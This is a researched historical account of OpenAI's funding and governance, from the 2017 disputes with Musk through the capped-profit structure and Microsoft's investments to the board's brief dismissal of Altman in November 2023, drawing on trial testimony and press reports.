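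Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, made the bleakest assessment in January 2018. He estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, which Google's parent could easily afford from a profit of about $20 billion. Karpathy thought OpenAI's funding could never reach that scale, and that its open research might even make matters worse because Google could copy each advance and apply it with far more computers. But he also thought that if OpenAI became a company, building a product would distract from research, and investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for the research from car sales.

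### What donors gave

The announcement said Musk, Altman, Amazon Web Services and other funders had committed $1 billion. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) says Altman and Brockman had initially planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years. Levy's article, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Open AI*, said the donors would pay over a long period.

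| Year | Donations received | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |

These figures, from the filings that ProPublica collected, add up to $96.9 million in donations over three years, less than a tenth of the pledge.

Reports differ on how much Musk gave. PBS puts it at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) gives more than $44 million, and OpenAI says less than $45 million. The PBS figure may cover a shorter period. By any of these figures, Musk was a very large donor but gave a small fraction of what he had offered to guarantee. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website had contributed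 nothing.

### The 2017 talks

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that the nonprofit form still suited OpenAI. Brockman proposed that it become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. Their messages about this appear in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit.

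The founders discussed forming a public benefit corporation (PBC), which they called a "B-corp". Call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show that Musk wanted something "essentially philanthropic" and thought the nonprofit should continue in some form. Sutskever preferred a company with a duty to the mission to an ordinary company. On 15 September, Musk's wealth manager registered a PBC for the purpose.

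They could not agree on who would control it. Messages from that month describe Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. He proposed to appoint four directors, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his control to diminish quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Altman later testified that he had not believed the control would be temporary, according to The Mendocino Voice. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk saying he might pass control to his children.

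On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, and did not want to make one possible under Musk. They also questioned why Altman so badly wanted to be chief executive.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not challenged Musk over control because they thought their equity was good enough. OpenAI had no outside shareholders at the time, but the prospect of owning shares had been enough to make two of its leaders neglect what they considered the most important question about the mission.

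Musk replied within minutes that they should either leave and start something themselves or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Altman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million after failing to get his way. If PBS is right that the gifts ended in May, Musk stopped giving before the talks collapsed. OpenAI says he withheld money during the negotiations and that another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs. Musk held no shares in the charity, but its dependence on his gifts gave him some of the power of a major investor.

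### Brockman's notes and Musk's departure

Brockman's private notes suggest that personal wealth also mattered. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that the judge in Musk's case thought the notes could suggest an intention to deceive, and adds that they can also be read innocently. OpenAI says Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for resuming his support, and never accepted them. Brockman testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit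 (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

The notes are better evidence of what Brockman wanted than of what he told Musk. Brockman also wrote in them that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that Sutskever thought they should try to make the nonprofit work.

They spent the next months looking for money. They considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about the idea, and Musk said it would make OpenAI lose its credibility. He wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, which OpenAI says would have given it a $1 billion budget immediately, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that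 OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. But he also reported that the people he had approached had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

Musk left the board in February. According to Fortune (2023), the public explanation was that his role conflicted with Tesla's own AI work. OpenAI says he told staff that only Tesla could raise enough money to compete, and encouraged them to look for billions elsewhere.

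### The Charter

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles due for release the following week. It gave OpenAI the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. The draft defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work, and the published Charter dropped the word "creative".

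In the clause on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which is more a statement of priorities than a duty that members of the public could enforce. OpenAI expects to need substantial resources and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, which would become harder once they owned shares.

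Under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. To prevent a race that leaves no time for precautions, it also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

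An ordinary company could hardly promise to stop competing with a rival, because its shareholders might lose everything if it did. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. The founders might never have accepted the most likely candidate, Google's DeepMind, because they had spent three years warning each other about both companies.

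In the clause on technical leadership, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In the final clause, it promises to cooperate with other institutions and provide public goods such as published research. But it expects safety and security concerns to reduce publication in future, which made official a view Sutskever had held privately in 2016.

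The Charter does not promise that OpenAI will remain a nonprofit. A week before sending the draft, Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in, an early version of the capped-profit structure that OpenAI adopted in 2019.

### Money or control

The talks with Musk ended over control. All four men had been willing to form a for-profit company, and the others rejected both his terms and Tesla's budget even though they badly needed money. Musk's departure settled that dispute, but OpenAI still looked for investors, so the shortage of money was a separate reason to abandon a purely nonprofit structure.

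Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The 2018 donations partly support his claim, since OpenAI sought $100 million and raised just under $50 million, as The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports. But in September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations. Altman was less hopeful, but mentioned that one potential donor, apparently the OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky, might arrange about $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and thought more money would not yet speed up the work.

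Donors might therefore have supported OpenAI for another year or two, but nothing in the emails suggests that they would have given billions. This limit mattered because the founders wanted to build AGI before Google, and the Charter made staying at the cutting edge part of the mission. A charity that studied AI safety and advised governments could have done a great deal with $50 million a year.

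## The capped-profit company, 2019 to 2023

In March 2019 OpenAI began taking investors' money through a new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise so much while serving its mission. It therefore devised a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

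Altman, who became the company's chief executive, later called it a "strange intermediate" with some of the benefits of capitalism "but not too much". The remark appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which lawyers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring.

### How the structure worked

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a legal form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers would not donate billions but accepted a share of future profits with no vote on management. They could not vote out the nonprofit's directors either, because the directors chose their own successors.

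Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. The agreement was stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors give profit the most weight. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the company could also reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI. Investors might therefore wait many years for a payout.

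Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors or staff. The first board under these rules had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders.

The charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, one of the outsiders, had invested in OpenAI LP. Hoffman also sat on the board of Microsoft, which became the largest investor four months later. The published rule dealt only with directors who held stakes in the partnership, so it did not cover his duties to Microsoft.

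OpenAI also withheld AGI from its investors. Microsoft's licences covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, as VentureBeat reported. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Not for Private Gain suggests that the nonprofit could have subsidised access to AGI or even given it to a government.

This reservation, which lasted until October 2025, could have mattered more than the cap, because it covered who would control the technology as well as who would profit from it. But it depended on the directors' judgement, because OpenAI's definition of AGI is very open to argument. The board also had a strong reason to put off declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, because the declaration would have denied the company's best technology to its main supplier of money and computers.

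### The arithmetic of the cap

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would take effect only after $1 billion in returns. If that investment's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

The nonprofit would therefore receive large sums only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites 2023 reporting that the nonprofit's ordinary stake was about 2%, plus the right to all profits above the caps. Even if OpenAI had become very profitable, investors and staff would have received almost all of the profits below the caps.

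OpenAI's leaders expected far more than that. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes Brockman as writing that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", so that all but a fraction would return to the world. Under that expectation, a 100-times cap would leave most of the money to the public.

Others thought the cap was too high to matter. Feldman and colleagues quote an Observer article that said it "might as well not exist". In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, many of which Musk's lawyers had selected to support his case.

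The 100-times cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower, since later investors took less risk. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was down to single digits. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is roughly seven times the money, which is consistent with Altman's statement.

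In November 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the 100-times cap by 20% a year from 2025. Compounding makes this a very large change:

| Annual increases of 20% | Cap | Most that a $10 million investment could return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | $1 billion |
| 5 | 249 times | $2.49 billion |
| 10 | 619 times | $6.19 billion |
| 20 | 3,834 times | $38.3 billion |

Evidence from the 2026 trial supports part of The Economist's report. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting the $92 billion return. GeekWire reports that a footnote provided for a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. At that rate the figure would roughly double in four years and reach about $570 billion after ten years and $3.5 trillion after twenty. The memo is good evidence that Microsoft's own terms included the increase, but for the first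 investors' 100-times cap, the evidence is still The Economist's report.

If a company keeps growing, its investors' returns will eventually pass a fixed cap. But with a cap that rises by 20% a year, investors who were below it in 2025 would reach it only if their total returns then grew faster than 20% a year. OpenAI had a reasonable motive for agreeing to the increase, because it could delay payouts indefinitely and investors usually want compensation for waiting. But the increase also meant that the public would receive less the longer AGI took to become profitable.

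Obsolete describes a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and Microsoft receives less than 1% of that value. Microsoft's share could have been about 11% if its $92 billion had first grown for twenty years.

The caps were probably not meaningless, however. Obsolete argues that OpenAI would not have spent political capital on removing them in 2025 unless investors saw a real chance of reaching them.

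### Microsoft's money

Microsoft was reluctant at first. In 2017 it turned down OpenAI's request for much more computing power because the cost was too high, so OpenAI went to Google. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm and asked colleagues whether its big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

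Scott testified in 2026 that the donor he had in mind was his friend Hoffman, not Musk. GeekWire reported from the trial that Scott learned over dinner later in 2018 that Hoffman was investing in the new company. This answered Scott's question about Hoffman, but not about the other donors.

Microsoft reconsidered because of Google's progress. In June 2019 Scott told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he had become very worried about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training AI models. The next month Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and it had an option to invest a second billion. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020.

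In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but neither company disclosed this until January 2023. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) reported a further $10 billion investment, announced on 23 January, less than two months after the launch of ChatGPT. That brought the total to about $13 billion.

According to Feldman and colleagues, Microsoft would reportedly receive up to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, along with a 49% stake. At 75%, OpenAI would have to earn about $17.3 billion in profit before Microsoft recovered its $13 billion. Microsoft also had a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's summary of a report in The Information. OpenAI would owe this share even in years when it made a loss, which gave Microsoft an interest in fast sales growth long before OpenAI became profitable.

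Microsoft could also earn money as OpenAI's supplier. Hood pointed out in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return. The cap limited Microsoft's return on its investment, but Microsoft still stood to gain if OpenAI became a bigger customer.

### How much control the nonprofit kept

The case for the 2019 structure is that it raised the money and left the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI had raised $130.5 million in donations, according to Not for Private Gain, and Microsoft alone committed about 100 times as much. Microsoft had no seat on the board. In May 2023, GeekWire quoted Nadella calling Musk's claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI "factually not correct" and saying that Microsoft had a noncontrolling interest. Altman told the Senate the same month that the nonprofit fully controlled the business, that the caps were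 legally binding and that most directors were independent and held no equity.

But Microsoft had more power than a passive investor. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that limited partners had to approve, including changes to the company's structure, payouts and any merger or dissolution. Approval had to come from partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft's share was 85%, and at one point 98%, so none of these decisions could pass without its consent. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had never rejected a request. This could mean that Microsoft used its power lightly, or that OpenAI never asked for anything Microsoft would have refused.

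Microsoft's veto over mergers may have weakened an unusual promise by OpenAI. In March 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. Microsoft gained its veto four months later. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging. All investors were also supposed to accept that the Charter came first, so a court might have had to decide which agreement prevailed.

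Microsoft's influence came from OpenAI's dependence on it as well as from its legal rights. Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, quotes a critic who called the structure "basically a time bomb" because OpenAI relied on one corporation for most of its cash and computing power. Musk's donations had given him similar influence in 2017, though on a much smaller scale.

Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI moved most of its staff into the new company and offered them equity like that of a start-up, but with capped returns. A cap changes an employee's incentives only if the employee expects to reach it. Otherwise, another dollar of profit is worth as much to them as it would be in an ordinary company. The rule on directors' stakes protected board votes, but researchers and managers made most of the daily decisions about what to build and how soon to release it.

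The nonprofit also had little ability of its own to supervise them. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The board had the legal power to stop the launch of ChatGPT, but two of its directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned about the launch from Twitter. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

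### What changed at OpenAI

As soon as OpenAI announced the new company, people accused it of abandoning its mission. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) recalls deciding not to share a post on the subject widely because "lots of people were yelling". TechCrunch reported fears that OpenAI would become just like other AI start-ups. Feldman and colleagues also date the erosion of its nonprofit status to March 2019. At that point the critics were mostly making a prediction, because OpenAI's work had not yet changed along with its legal form.

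OpenAI said in the announcement that its daily work would stay the same and that it would focus "exclusively" on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe AGI. It abandoned that plan in 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3 and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model. Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

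While negotiating Microsoft's 2021 investment, Altman told the company's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The message is weak evidence that Microsoft's returns had become important to OpenAI's decisions, because any chief executive might flatter an investor this way during a negotiation.

The events of 2022 are stronger evidence of mission drift. Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most often inside OpenAI that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman had told her the same thing. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business for corporate customers. An investor's conditions were helping to set the laboratory's priorities,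 which is the kind of drift the founders had feared in 2015. This happened while the nonprofit had full legal control and every investor's return was capped.

Microsoft also took an interest in when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella whether he had a preference on timing, and Nadella answered that sooner was best. OpenAI launched a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February. But Altman had already hoped to launch it by the end of January because OpenAI had run out of computing capacity. It had 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people.

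OpenAI also became more secretive about its research. It published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020, though it did not release the model. In March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training data out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

Commercial pressure is only one possible reason OpenAI became less open. Before OpenAI had any investors, Sutskever and the Charter had both predicted that it would. In February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart because keeping methods secret for safety also keeps them from competitors.

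Rivalry with Google could have had the same effect without investors. Vice cited a report in Wired that OpenAI adopted the capped-profit form to compete with laboratories such as DeepMind. *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, an investigation listed by Gwern, also blamed competitive pressure for eroding the laboratory's early idealism. A laboratory trying to beat Google would have had reasons to keep its methods secret and hurry its work however it was funded, although without investors it would not have had a revenue target to satisfy Microsoft.

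Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for more than six months for safety work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). This counts against the idea that revenue decided everything, since an earlier release could have helped with the 2022 target. But Altman was asking senators to trust the company when he said this, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, with an older model, during the same months.

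## The nonprofit board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. The board gave way after almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, although no court, regulator or shareholder had overruled it.

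### The five days

Three directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had not replaced them. Of the six who remained, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. The Economist reported that OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the board add or remove directors. The majority could act in writing, without a meeting or warning. Sutskever and the three outsiders had the four votes they needed, but the earlier board of nine would have required five.

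Sutskever had prepared the case against Altman in secret, according to his sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support his complaints about Altman. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He did not show Altman the memo because he believed Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

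On Friday the four directors used their legal powers to remove Altman and Brockman from the nonprofit's board and replace Altman as chief executive with Murati, the chief technology officer, on an interim basis. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples. The board expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft had received little notice. It said in its first statement, reported by O'Brien (2023), that it "remains committed to Mira and their team".

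By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign but let the deadline pass. They also spoke to Anthropic about a merger. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". The talks soon collapsed over practical obstacles. Sutskever recalled that the other directors had been much keener on the merger than he was. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied this. A merger would probably also have needed Microsoft's consent, because of the veto it had gained in 2019.

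On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The board instead made a second appointment, naming Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, chief executive. Microsoft responded by hiring Altman and Brockman for a new AI research team. It also assured all of OpenAI's employees that they could have jobs there, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

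On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever's change of mind made no legal difference, because the three outsiders were still a majority of the four remaining directors and could have kept Shear in place indefinitely.

Late on Tuesday they agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, though Sutskever kept his job as chief scientist. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Bloomberg had reported that Taylor was on investors' list of possible directors. Altman and Brockman returned to work without their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. Laird (2023) reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*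 that Microsoft gained a non-voting seat. Microsoft gave it up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns.

### Why the decision did not hold

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make a decision from effective control over it. In its model, a boss who knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate recommends. This describes OpenAI's board fairly well before November 2023, because the board depended on managers to tell it what the company was doing. But that weekend the board overruled the managers. It lost because other people could take away the staff, money and computing that OpenAI needed, a kind of power that doesn't depend on knowing more than the board.

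The staff had a direct financial interest in the outcome. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI had been valued at $29 billion earlier in 2023, so a stake worth $1 million then would have fetched about $3 million, ignoring dilution. Employees had previously had few chances to sell. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, according to reporting cited in *Amoral Drift*. Thrive completed its purchase in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion.

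This gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but does not prove that they signed for money. The board had given them almost no explanation. Many may have admired Altman, and Toner later said that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. Leaving for Microsoft could have cost them their OpenAI shares, unless Microsoft made up the loss. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity. He signed to stop the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

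Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable. They did not have to find new jobs individually or raise money for a new company, because OpenAI's largest investor would employ them all and already had the computers they used. Microsoft could also have cut off OpenAI's computing, which Fortune (2023) called an even bigger trump card than its money. Altman had told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. But Microsoft needed OpenAI too, and its share price fell when news of the dismissal broke. Hiring the staff would have protected much of what Microsoft had paid for.

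The directors could still have refused. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. A charity's directors may let a business fail if keeping it going would defeat the charity's purpose. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought she was "definitely" wrong in November 2023.

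Microsoft's offer greatly weakened the case for letting OpenAI fail. If the board had held out, most of the same people would probably have built similar technology at an ordinary company, under Altman and with no nonprofit overseeing them. By giving in, the directors at least kept OpenAI under a nonprofit board. Someone who cared only about the mission might have made the same choice, so the decision does not show that the directors put profit first.

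### What the dispute was about

The OpenAI board's announcement did not give AI safety as a reason for the dismissal, and most of the later evidence is about the chief executive's honesty. Even so, people who believe that profit defeated safety at OpenAI often cite the dismissal as their main example. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose* (2024) says the board acted "due to safety concerns" and that the profit motive then overpowered it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) also describes AI safety as the stated reason.

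The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

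OpenAI released only this summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) adds that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI was also reviewing a decision it had already reversed. These are reasons for caution, but the summary is not entirely favorable to Altman, since it acknowledges that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons.

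Testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit mostly agrees. Toner said the dismissal had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

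Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so the memo and her testimony are largely one witness's evidence. Sutskever did not check her claims with the other executives involved. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

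Honesty and safety are also hard to separate in this case. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's start-up fund. If she is right, the directors could doubt their ability to supervise safety or conflicts of interest without thinking that any particular model was dangerous. So although the dispute seems to have been about candour, as WilmerHale found, it also bore on the mission.

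### Could a better board have won?

Even people sympathetic to the directors' aims have criticised how they acted. IMD, a Swiss business school, called the episode "a howler of an own goal" that left supporters of faster AI development in charge and made safety concerns harder to raise. WilmerHale found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

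The board's choice of interim chief executive was perhaps its worst mistake. It announced its "utmost confidence" in Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. But Murati testified that she had wanted him to stay in charge and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart, and over the weekend she planned to rehire him. The directors were relying on her to hold the company together, but had apparently not made sure that she agreed with their decision.

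A slower process was also risky, because it would have given Altman time to organise and the directors could not lose a single vote. After Toner published an article in October that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI, Altman and Sutskever had discussed asking her to leave the board, an idea Sutskever supported at one point. In March 2024 Altman apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

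Before the dismissal, the directors could have prepared a detailed public explanation, found a successor who supported them and spoken to Microsoft. These steps might have persuaded enough employees to stay. But they would not have changed the share sale or OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers, so even a well-prepared board could have lost.

Another legal form might not have helped either. The directors of an ordinary company would also struggle if 97% of the staff threatened to join a rival. But they might have had large shareholders to warn them beforehand or support them afterwards. The nonprofit's outside directors were rather distant from the business. Sutskever did not often speak to Toner or McCauley in 2023, and saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met.

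Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) considers whether the directors breached their duty of loyalty and sees no apparent conflict of interest, unless they acted mainly to keep themselves in office as a bloc of "effective altruists", members of a movement that gives great weight to risks from AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) is more concerned about the staff revolt, which it compares to "informal unionization without the actual union". It warns that the revolt could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their boards.

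### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift* treats the dismissal as part of a longer process. Its title comes from a 2017 paper in which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained why companies listed on the stock market tend to abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. If the bidder pays $10 more than the current price for each share, someone with 100 shares gains $1,000, and their decision has almost no effect on whether the bid succeeds. Even shareholders who dislike pollution will therefore tend to sell. Directors expect this, so they start polluting first to raise the share price and keep control. Many directors also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

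OpenAI had closed off this route, because its investors could not vote out the board or sell control to a bidder. *Amoral Drift* argues that the danger came instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who provide something the company cannot replace and who also own a share of its future profits. A salaried engineer usually prefers a stable employer, but an engineer who also holds valuable shares has a reason to favour riskier and more profitable choices. An ordinary investor has the same interest in profit but cannot stop the company's work by leaving. The chapter concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic may have addressed the wrong problem when they weakened their shareholders.

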